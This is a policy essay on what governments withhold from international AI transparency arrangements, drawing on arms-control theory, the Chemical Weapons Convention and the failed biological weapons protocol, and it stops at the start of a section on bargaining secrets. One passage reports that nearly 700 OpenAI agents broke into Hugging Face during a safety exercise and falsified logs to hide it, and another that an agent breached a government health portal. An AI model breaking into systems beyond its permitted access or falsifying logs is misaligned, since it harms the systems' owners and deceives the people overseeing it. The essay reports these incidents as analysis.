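# Information States Withhold from International AI Transparency Arrangements

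## What governments now tell each other about AI

International AI transparency arrangements are the standing practices, binding or voluntary, by which states or their firms give other states information about artificial intelligence. Five matter most: a reporting scheme for companies, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for the G7; a shared scientific report; a United Nations panel of scientists and an accompanying intergovernmental dialogue; a network of national testing institutes; and a dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026. The scientific report and the network of institutes grew out of the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which both the United States and China attended. The reporting scheme began in the G7, the UN panel and dialogue in the General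 Assembly, and the US-China arrangement in trade talks between the two countries. None of the five is based on a treaty or gives a government the right to inspect anything in another country.

A good deal of information passes through international AI transparency arrangements, but very little of it concerns governments' military and intelligence AI programmes, how much computing power each country has, the models that companies run privately before or instead of releasing them, how developers train their models, or what governments learn from their own tests of those models.

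### Four terms

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Such a model is ordinary a year or two later, so facts about it lose much of their sensitivity with age. A handful of firms, most of them American or Chinese, build nearly all frontier models, so companies rather than governments hold much of what a government might disclose about AI.

*Compute* is the processing power that developers use to train and run models, mostly supplied by specialised chips in large data centres. Training uses it in one long burst, while running a model uses a little for each answer. Engineers measure the total in arithmetic operations. A country's *compute stock* is all the compute it owns or can call on at a given date.

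*Model weights* are the numbers a model learns in training. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. Anyone with the weights file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the expensive work that produced it. Some developers publish their weights, as Meta did with this model, while others guard them as their most valuable property.

An *evaluation* tests what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might have the model attack a mock corporate network to see how far it gets, or try to get it to help with a pathogen. A *government evaluation* is one that a state body runs. The best known of these bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was renamed in autumn 2026 to include "Super Intelligence". An evaluation produces a method, a score and,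 often, a record of how the model succeeded, and some of these are much more dangerous to share than others.

### The multilateral channels

The G7 scheme is named after Hiroshima, where the group's leaders met in 2023. Later that year they issued a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework to show how firms were applying it. Firms that join fill in a questionnaire on how they identify and manage risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and mark AI-made content, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. Because the answers are public, every government, including China's, gets the same information, and a firm has no reason to write anything it would not tell a competitor. The questions cover the practices of companies but not those of states. A firm can meet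 the scheme's terms with a three-paragraph description of its policy for protecting model weights.

Scientists rather than firms write the International AI Safety Report. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated members to a panel that advises the writers. The writers synthesise existing research. Governments are not required to give them documents, and a testing institute's unpublished results cannot appear in the report unless the institute releases them. The report gives governments a useful common reading of public evidence, but this differs from transparency because it does not disclose what governments hold privately.

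The UN General Assembly created a second scientific body in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, together with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's forty experts serve in a personal capacity, and the Assembly confirmed them in February 2026 over an American vote against. Each year they summarize existing research for the Dialogue, a meeting open to all member states and scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel has wider political reach than the Safety Report because every UN member has a voice in it. Like the Safety Report, however, it is a weak source of new facts because it cannot require governments to answer questions. The Assembly also limited both bodies to the non-military domain, so member states chose to exclude military information from the start.

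Only the network of testing institutes brings together people who have handled unpublished facts about frontier models. Its ten founding members in 2024 were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the title. They compare testing methods and run joint tests, in which several institutes put the same questions to the same model and look at why their scores differ. An early exercise used Llama 3.1 405B, which suited the purpose and required nobody to reveal anything, because anyone could already download it. When an institute learns about an unreleased model under an agreement with the developer, it keeps that information to itself unless both agree otherwise.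 Membership in the network does not entitle other institutes to it.

Regulators receive more information than governments share through any of these channels. The EU's AI Office, for example, can demand technical documentation from developers that sell models in Europe, but it does so as a regulator of firms and has no obligation to share the contents with the US, Chinese or Japanese governments.

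### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The fifth channel is the only one that directly links the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. It grew out of economic and trade consultations shortly before the September summit, where the two countries' negotiating teams discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used those meetings to press for an incident channel, Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then endorsed the idea during Xi's state visit to Washington, and each government published its own account.

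The American and Chinese accounts agree that there will be a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency, reports that the dialogue is meant to "exchange views" and that the next round will be in November. The White House, in the fact sheet that Berkowitz describes, promised a meeting "by November". The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, the term Trump prefers, but the Chinese foreign ministry kept to "AI" in the passages quoted in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Since the White House uses SI as a plain substitute for AI, the change of name probably does not limit the agreement to very advanced systems. But neither account defines either term, and a government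 that wanted to keep quiet about an incident could argue that the system involved was not intelligent enough to count.

Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what notice each side would give the other. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder whom AFP consulted, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed at the same summit to speed up work on military crisis communications. The military channel is separate from the AI one, so a fault in a weapon system might plausibly belong to either or to neither.

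Several analysts have suggested what the definition could cover. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, usually by operating software.) Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would set the bar at serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and wants both leaders told quickly about anything involving nuclear command systems. Triolo's threshold would require a notice almost every time an agent gained such access, while Chan's might not be met for years.

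Over the summer, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, during a safety exercise, and tried to hide the breach by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters account that VOA cites. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked how one government would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack if agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way. The government could simply say that the breach was an accident, but to be believed it would probably have to say which system was running, what task the developer had set and what the logs recorded. No other channel carries such facts about unreleased models or internal tests. Triolo remarked that the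 channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, and a believable message would probably have to include some.

Bessent gave the fullest American statement of purpose on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said Washington expected the two countries to share "best practices" for testing advanced models ahead of release and for making sure that people stay in charge of the technology, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries. Best practices are methods, such as how long to test, whether to switch the safeguards off first,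 and how to keep the model from detecting the test. Bessent did not name a model or promise to share test results, and he stated an expectation rather than a commitment.

Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen, where the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders met on 18 and 19 November. According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, Trump said afterwards that both men thought minimal safeguards were a good thing, but when a reporter asked what that meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) noted that by 20 November China had published its readout of the meeting and the White House had not. Bessent later described a spoken understanding that humans must stay involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control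 of military SI* found no written statement of it.

The dialogue was separate from the leaders' conversation, and there is little evidence about it. The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and were preparing for it through their trade-consultation channels. It described the September talks, chaired by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, as the first round. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published after the summit, still described the next dialogue as due in November, which is consistent with a date after the summit. It remains unconfirmed whether the delegations met on the 27th and whether either brought anything on testing.

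Even a successful meeting would have conveyed little information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might already be near the most the relationship would allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said the realistic aim was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. That conversation would be worth having, but it would change almost nothing about what states withhold in the five categories.

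### What counts as withheld

*Withheld information* is information that a state holds, or could lawfully obtain, and chooses not to pass on. The definition excludes information that the state neither holds nor could lawfully obtain, and information that it fails to pass on without choosing to. Both are easy to mistake for secrecy.

The plainest case of withholding is when a state has a fact and does not share it. For example, a defence ministry that fields a target-recognition model knows, or should know, how often the model confuses a civilian lorry with a military one, because it has the test data. If it tells allies nothing, or only that the system "performs well", it is withholding the error rate.

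Sometimes a government lacks information about AI because it lets firms keep it. In October 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industrial supply, to order developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations to the federal government, along with the results of their safety tests and details of who held the weights. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Washington stopped collecting information it had recently claimed the power to require. Critics disputed whether the act gave the government that power. If it did not, the government could not lawfully obtain the size of a training run without a new law, and only the firm was withholding it. The same fact may therefore count as withheld by the state in one country and not in another. Chinese laboratories have much less legal room to refuse their own government,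 so Beijing can less easily say that a fact is beyond its reach.

A government may also fail to share information because it does not have it. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July 2026, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were the likely culprits, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. Between those dates, no government could have warned another that an American developer's agents were responsible, because the developer did not yet know. Triolo's condition for the US–China channel addresses this problem. He told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, a government may be silent on the channel only because its officials know no more than the newspapers have reported.

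Governments also leave some information unshared because nobody has requested it. For example, a government could count the autonomous agents its ministries run on an ordinary working day, but none of the five channels includes that question. No government has refused to answer it, and the number might not embarrass anyone.

It is not always clear whether a state has withheld information or was never asked for it, because states also design the questionnaires. When the General Assembly excluded military matters from the UN panel's scope, its members ensured that the panel would not ask them about these. Such an exclusion is good evidence that states chose not to share the information, as is a classification rule or a refusal on the record. Silence alone is weaker evidence. National compute stocks are the hardest of the five categories to judge. No channel covers them, and some governments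 may not have an accurate total, though most could assemble one if they wished. They count as withheld only to the extent that a government has the figure, or the legal means to get it, and prefers not to share it.

### The five categories against the channels

The table shows what each channel's terms provide for and, where it has a record, what it has carried. "General statements" are descriptions of policy, practice or risk. "Specific data" are figures or results about an identifiable model, facility or programme. The entries marked "expected" for the US–China dialogue are based on Bessent's speech, not on any confirmed exchange, and the dialogue's only entry on military matters is the spoken understanding. The two entries of specific data represent less disclosure than they appear to, because the Safety Report can only repeat test results an institute has already published, and the network's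 joint tests cover models its members have agreed to examine together.

| Withheld category | G7 reporting framework | International AI Safety Report | UN panel and Global Dialogue | Network of testing institutes | US–China dialogue and incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military and intelligence AI programmes | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | General statements |
| National compute stocks | Nothing | General statements | General statements | Nothing | Nothing |
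| Unreleased and internally used models | General statements | General statements | General statements | Nothing | General statements (expected) |
| Training methods, data and model weights | General statements | General statements | General statements | Nothing | Nothing |
| Results of governments' own tests | Nothing | Specific data (already public) | General statements | Specific data (joint tests only) | General statements (expected) |

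## Security reasons for secrecy

A state has a security reason for withholding information when the information would help a rival attack it, evade its defences or outbuild it. A navy, for example, hides where its submarines patrol because a rival that knew could find and attack them. In other cases, a government would like a rival to know a fact, such as that a suspicious laboratory does only civilian work, but the visit that proved it might also show the rival how to break into the laboratory. Information that proves a state is keeping an agreement can also expose it to attack, a problem political scientists call the *transparency–security trade-off*.

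### Why two rivals can both want a deal and not get one

Coe and Vaynman (2019) introduced the concept in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, starting from the cost of weapons. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and when two rivals arm only to end up with much the same balance of power, both would have done better to agree on that balance and keep the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this explanation incomplete, because a state can prove that it is not arming by admitting inspectors. Fear of cheating prevents a deal only if something keeps states from admitting them.

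One argument for secrecy is that inspectors learn more than they need to verify compliance. Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learn how to attack it, and a rival state cannot credibly promise never to use that information.

They formalise the argument as a game between two states. In each round one of them, the monitor, either makes the other an offer or takes a costly step against it, such as a military build-up or a war. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to arm in secret. Arming may take many rounds to succeed, and meanwhile the monitor has some chance of noticing. A deal deters secret arming when

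δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that arming succeeds in a given round, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the two sides preserve by avoiding an arms race or war. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than if the deal simply collapsed, k is the cost of a round of arming, and δ is a discount on future gains. The left side is what a cheater stands to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Better monitoring raises τ, and the lowest τ that satisfies the inequality is the *transparency requirement*.

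With inspections, peace must also be worth enough to give the monitor at least what it could get by exploiting the inspectors' findings in a war or an arms race, and the inspected state at least what it could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. Too much access breaks this condition, so access also has an upper limit, the *security requirement*.

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. A monitor that could see everything would spot cheating at once and respond as it would have without a deal, so signing would leave it no worse off. Their online appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm and both admit inspectors. In that version, a severe trade-off between transparency and security on either side is enough to prevent a deal.

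The appendix also explains why states without a deal stay closed. In the model, openness would weaken them in a conflict and bring them nothing in return. They are not trying to hide that they are arming, since everyone already assumes it. This reasoning applies fairly well to the five AI channels. None of them limits what a government may build, so a government that revealed its military programmes or computing stock through one of them would take on the risk without obtaining any restraint from its rivals.

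### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival needs to see 60% of a state's AI programme before it will believe that the state is keeping an agreement. If the state can safely show up to 75%, the two can settle on any level of access between 60% and 75%. If it can safely show only 40%, any access that would reassure the rival would endanger the state, so both go on arming although both would rather stop.

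The rival needs to see more than 60% when cheating could succeed quickly or greatly change the balance of power, or when the equipment is small, mobile or looks civilian. The figure also depends on the terms of the deal. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons matter much more against a rival that has none. The rival may be able to see part of what it needs without the owner's help. If its satellites and spies already show it 55%, the owner has to reveal only another five points. If they show it 60%, the two can make a deal without inspections, which Coe and Vaynman call a *closed deal*. They call a deal with inspections an *open deal*.

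How much inspection a state will accept depends mostly on what else the inspectors would find. A state will accept more if civilian firms run the relevant sites and a free press has already reported most of what there is to see. It will accept less if the army runs the sites and the government hides the state of the economy or quarrels among its officers, or if a rival is actively trying to harm it.

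The percentages treat every part of a programme as equally revealing. This simplification matters in practice because the few parts the rival most needs to see may be the most dangerous for the owner to reveal.

### Iraq, the interwar navies and the superpowers

Iraq had security reasons for secrecy after the Gulf War. By 1996 it had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, though it planned to revive them once sanctions ended. It could not convince the United States of this, and the United States invaded in 2003. The United States had good reason to want intrusive inspections, because its intelligence agencies had missed much of the earlier nuclear effort and learned about most of the biological programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. But it was also running a covert campaign to overthrow Saddam. According to the evidence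 Coe and Vaynman draw on, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The office that hid Iraq's weapons work also protected Saddam, and he lived in palaces large enough to conceal weapons. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these, and American officials took the obstruction as proof of guilt.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but never their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspections were clearly unnecessary for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspections could have dealt with this, as intrusive Allied supervision had already worked in Germany in the early 1920s. But Britain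 would not accept inspectors at home. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and ministers feared that if France saw "the bareness of the cupboard" it would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States had a similar worry about Japan and the defences of the Philippines.

In 1951 the CIA was already weighing how much Soviet inspectors might learn about the United States against how much Soviet concealment American inspectors might prevent. A 1964 proposal to freeze missile numbers failed after the United States asked for on-site inspections that neither side really wanted. The two countries signed SALT I in 1972 without such inspections. By then satellites could count Soviet launchers, so the negotiators limited launchers rather than missiles.

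The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 needed inspectors because the missiles it covered moved on vehicles and could be hidden from satellites. The United States first asked for inspections anytime and anywhere, then realised that this would give Soviet inspectors access to American stealth and radar secrets. The final treaty allowed permanent monitoring at the gates of one production site on each side. The Soviet site made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages, so American engineers designed a sensor that measured the second stage through the canister and revealed little else.

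### What the cases can and cannot show

The cases show that governments have recognised the trade-off and turned down deals because of it. How often it decides the outcome is less clear. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of all military spending over the past two centuries, but this figure measures the size of the races, and nobody has estimated how much the trade-off contributed to them.

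Each case also had other causes. In Iraq, the model assumes that Washington would have settled for verified disarmament, but Washington was trying to remove Saddam throughout the 1990s and might not have left a fully inspected Iraq alone. The USSR also disliked the 1964 freeze because it would have locked in an American lead in numbers. Vaynman later offered a different reason for the success of SALT I. She and Tristan Volpe argue that in the early 1960s the Soviet military and space programmes used the same rockets and launch sites, whereas by the 1970s the military missiles sat in silos and space rockets did not. If they are right, better satellites only partly explain that success.

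Officials' statements about inspections are also an imperfect guide to what they fear. The appendix reports that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and look bad. A government can also cite espionage when it wants to keep its weapons for some other reason.

An older study published by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, argued that the most serious problems in verification were political, because technical problems stay solved while détente can turn into confrontation almost overnight. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is difficult mainly because the trade-off between transparency and security is difficult. If strong monitoring were safe, governments could adopt it and satisfy the hawks who object to weak monitoring. This argument applies to hawks who fear cheating but not to those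 who want superiority. Coe and Vaynman answer that the second group should still prefer to get superiority as cheaply as possible, which seems optimistic.

### Why some technologies are worse than others

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains why the trade-off is mild for some weapons and severe for others. Nearly every technology has both military and civilian uses, so the paper compares technologies by how those uses overlap, based on two variables.

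*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the military and civilian versions are made on different production lines, how states deploy them, and how quickly an owner could convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, a rival asks for more access. *Integration* is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. High integration makes access more dangerous, because an inspector who examines one drone factory learns about other drones, the country's capacity to build more in wartime, and its manufacturers' commercial secrets.

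In the invented example, low distinguishability might raise the rival's 60% to 80%, while high integration lowers the owner's 75% to 50%. When a technology has both properties, both changes widen the gap, creating what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control. They tested the idea on twenty-four weapon technologies, counting some more than once because the technology changed over time, for a total of twenty-nine episodes.

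| | Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles from 1970. Best prospects for agreement. | 6 episodes, including nuclear technology. States accept intrusive inspections of a narrow range of sites. |
| **Many uses** | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft. States rely on their own intelligence or on tightly limited visits. | 5 episodes, including cyber weapons and drones. The "dead zone". |

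Anti-satellite weapons show how a technology can move into the dead zone. In the 1960s the United States was confident that it could identify a Soviet satellite carrying strategic weapons, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such weapons in orbit without providing for verification. By the late 1970s both countries had spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair or destroy it, and both militaries had come to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting. In the talks that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle among the banned weapons. The Americans refused, but could not work out how to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Talks failed in 1979, 1982 and 1989.

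The pattern across all the cases is persuasive, but the dead zone contains only five of them, and Vaynman and Volpe classified the cases themselves. The only agreement among those five, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. Vaynman and Volpe take this as support for their view, but the agreement could also be evidence that states will sometimes sign a ban they cannot verify.

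### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. The features that make a system military are likely to be hidden in its code, so a rival would need to inspect its inner workings to identify them. Because AI is being built into so many other systems, that inspection could also reveal a lot about unrelated weapons and products. They conclude that this will cause controls on military AI to fail even after its uses become less uncertain.

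This is a forecast, since AI was not among the twenty-four technologies. The set contains weapons and the platforms that carry them, and leaves out technologies that only improve other weapons, as much of military AI does. The forecast is probably right about finished models, because the same model can summarise contracts for a bank and intercepted messages for an intelligence agency, and a rival could not tell which by inspecting the weights. It is less convincing for AI as a whole. A rival can find a large data centre from orbit by its size and heavy power supply, much as the Admiralty could find a battleship, but cannot see what the chips are calculating. A government may therefore have a strong security reason to hide what it does with a model and a weaker one to hide that the data centre exists.

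AI also weakens the premise that both sides would gain from restraint. Unlike battleships, AI models bring in revenue, so a limit on building them would lose income as well as save money. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that their model leaves out agreements that sacrifice civilian activity to make monitoring easier, such as a hypothetical ban on all motor vehicles to make tanks easy to police. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, which applies their argument to AI, adds that a race whose winner might keep a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint. In Coe and Vaynman's model, restraint is possible despite large temptations if monitoring is good enough and safe enough. But it would still be hard to persuade a government that expects to win permanently to settle for a share.

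For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate conduct instead of possession. A government can detect an attack on a hospital network without knowing what models the attacker owns, but the evidence comes after the damage. The US–China incident channel is closer to this approach than to arms control, which may be one reason the two governments could agree to it.

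### When better monitoring is also better spying

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that whether better sensors and software make agreements easier depends on who controls them. Tools that work from outside a country's borders usually help, because the country has already lost whatever secrets they can reveal. Cheap small satellites are her clearest example. For tools that a state has to let in, she asks how far the host can limit what they collect and check that the limit has held, which she calls *demonstrable control*. A host can fix a camera's angle and resolution. It can choose an inspector's route and confiscate his notes, but it cannot control where he looks or find out what he remembers.

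A state that lets a rival use AI to analyse inspection data takes a security risk, because it does not know what the software might infer. The rival will not explain, since the same software may serve its intelligence agencies. Even ordinary inspections become riskier if inspectors can take their photographs home and combine them with everything else they hold. Vaynman writes that states used to have a fair idea of which details they needed to hide, and that AI makes this less clear.

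That was in 2021, and some of her evidence is now out of date. She was cautious about AI partly because image classifiers of the time made strange mistakes, and researchers could fool them with a few stickers on a road sign. Models have improved greatly since then, which strengthens the argument about spying. If a rival can learn more each year from the same limited information, a programme's owner can safely show less of it each year, even if the owner changes nothing. Information that a government safely disclosed in 2021 might also be more revealing now.

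Vaynman also notes that AI can generate convincing satellite images of roads and buildings that do not exist, which might help a state protect unrelated secrets but would be more useful for hiding violations. She expects AI on balance to make agreements less likely, and she thinks cameras and human eyes may remain the main tools of inspection because everyone understands how much inspectors can steal with them.

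### Embarrassment

Some secrets protect an institution rather than a country. In August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, argued in the Politburo against letting foreign inspectors visit Soviet forces in Europe. He warned that they would find weak and disorganised divisions and "see all that shame". The political leaders outvoted him. Eduard Shevardnadze, then foreign minister, later wrote that opposition to inspections had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Coe and Vaynman interpret this as Soviet leaders discovering that the trade-off between transparency and security had been mild. It also suggests that the leaders had relied for years on the military to judge the danger of inspections, even though the military had the most to hide.

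Some secrets are kept both for security and to avoid embarrassment. A division's disorganisation embarrasses its marshal and is useful to an enemy. Britain's empty cupboard was a political disgrace and also a real weakness, which made the bluff worth keeping up. Iraq is harder to classify, because much of the threat from inspections was to Saddam's own survival. Coe and Vaynman count his survival as security because it is what the Iraqi government was trying to secure.

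One test of a security reason for secrecy is what a rival could do with the information that it cannot do now. For example, a defence ministry may have a targeting model that sometimes mistakes civilian lorries for military ones. If the ministry published the conditions in which the model fails, such as fog or a certain pattern of paint, an enemy could use them to hide its vehicles. The overall rate of mistaken strikes on civilians would be much less useful to the enemy, and would mainly interest voters, courts and the families of the dead. The ministry therefore has a good security reason to withhold the conditions and a much weaker one to withhold the rate.

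The ministry's behaviour is also evidence of its motives. If it releases the error rate in years when the figure is good and classifies it when the figure is bad, it is probably protecting its reputation, because an enemy would find the number about equally useful either way. The same suspicion applies if rival intelligence services already have the information, or if the ministry withholds it even from a parliamentary committee with security clearance, which could read it without revealing it to foreign governments.

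## Commercial and bargaining reasons for secrecy

Governments also withhold information for commercial and bargaining reasons, even when it would not help anyone attack them. They may want to keep it from a firm's competitors, including those in friendly countries. They may also gain an advantage in negotiations by keeping a rival uncertain or by offering to disclose the information later. Officials seldom explain which reason applies, and they have some incentive to cite security in every case, because courts and allies are slowest to question it.

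### Trade secrets

Article 39 of TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO), is the nearest thing to an international definition of a trade secret. It sets three conditions: the information must not be generally known or easily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

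A particular combination of well-known parts can meet these conditions, so an AI developer could claim a training recipe as a trade secret even if every step had been published. The definition also does not depend on how much the public would benefit from disclosure. A developer that discovered an easy way to strip the safeguards from its model could plausibly call the discovery a trade secret if competitors would pay for it.

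Article 39 of the TRIPS Agreement gives narrow protection to secrets that firms hand to governments. When a government demands unpublished test data before it approves a new drug or farm chemical, it must guard the data against unfair commercial use and, with some exceptions, against disclosure. One exception is disclosure necessary to protect the public. This provision does not mention AI, so a government's duty to protect an AI developer's test results depends on its own law and its agreement with the developer. In the United States, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authority commits a crime.

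One reason a government might keep a firm's secrets even from its allies is that the firm's competitors may be based in those countries. France, Canada and South Korea all have AI developers that could save months of work with an American laboratory's methods, and allied governments sometimes help their own companies. In 1991 Pierre Marion, a former head of French foreign intelligence, acknowledged that his service had spied on American technology firms.

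Governments also depend on firms' willingness to share information. Developers let American and British testers examine unreleased models largely by agreement, and a developer whose methods reached a competitor through a foreign institute could refuse the next test. TRIPS similarly protects confidential information. When one member investigates another member's firm for abusive licensing, Article 40 requires the second government to supply relevant public information, but confidential information only if its own law permits and the two governments have agreed on safeguards.

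Firms can easily claim commercial secrecy for more information than its commercial value justifies. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) argues that firms can invoke trade secrets under the EU's AI Act with very little evidence, and that the act's confidentiality article never defines the standard of strict necessity it relies on. Tran also cites an estimate that openly available language models trail proprietary ones by five to twelve months. The estimate measures performance and is not direct evidence about methods, but if the lag is about that long, most of the information about a model that is commercially valuable to hide today will be worth much less in two years.

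### Business secrets under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors visit commercial plants because equipment that makes pesticides can also make nerve agents. Chemical companies worried that inspectors would steal their manufacturing processes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, therefore has detailed secrecy rules, and OPCW (2019) calls them essential to its work because the inspections are so intrusive. Under OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the organisation may require only the minimum information it needs, whether the site is civil or military.

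The convention's toughest tool is the *challenge inspection*, in which one member accuses another of cheating and names a site for inspectors to visit. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, bars nationals of the accusing and accused states from the inspection team. The host must let the team into the site within 108 hours of its arrival in the country, but the two negotiate how much the inspectors see, an arrangement called *managed access*. The host may clear papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit the inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they pick at random.

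A full analysis of waste samples from a pesticide plant would reveal a good deal to a competitor about how the plant runs. Under managed access, the host can also limit the analysis to detecting chemicals listed in the treaty or their breakdown products, so that inspectors can check for weapons while learning little about the pesticides.

In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that what it has covered is unrelated to the accusation. It might lift part of a cover, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The host cannot lawfully use commercial or security secrecy to hide a violation.

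The rules give a host more freedom to protect its security secrets than its firms' secrets. It has a right to take whatever measures are necessary to protect national security, but for business property it must allow the greatest degree of access it can, taking into account any constitutional obligations. A government that wants to keep inspectors away from a commercial process therefore has a reason to describe the process as a matter of national security.

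Managed access has worked well in routine inspections. OPCW inspectors have made thousands of visits to commercial plants, and the chemical industry has tolerated them. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the first twenty-five years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so nobody knows how the rules would work against a host with something to hide. The United States also made exceptions for itself in its law implementing the convention, which lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis.

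### The collapse of the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations in Geneva that the United States would not accept the draft, and the talks never recovered. He argued that the draft would put national security and confidential business information at risk and would still fail to catch cheats.

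Business secrets were harder to protect in biology than in chemistry. A drug company may spend years improving a microbe that makes its product, and anyone with a single swab from the fermentation tank can grow that microbe. (Model weights pose much the same problem.) American drug companies lobbied hard against routine visits but were more willing to accept inspections that followed a specific accusation.

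Commercial confidentiality was probably not the only reason the protocol failed. Late in the talks, the draft article on confidentiality contained only four disputed passages and its annex another six, which suggests that most delegations expected to settle the matter. Mahley said that no redrafting would make the protocol acceptable. If business secrets had been the main obstacle, the United States could have asked for tighter managed access along the lines of the chemical treaty. In September 2001, the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, including building a model of a germ bomb. The protocol's declarations and visits might have exposed such work. Commercial confidentiality gave the protocol's opponents a respectable argument and a well-organised lobby, but the United States also had security reasons to reject it.

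### Why rivals misrepresent their strength

In both treaties, the argument was over how to protect a secret whose content mattered. A bargaining secret can matter simply because the other side is unsure of it. The standard account is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which the American political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight when both lose something by fighting.

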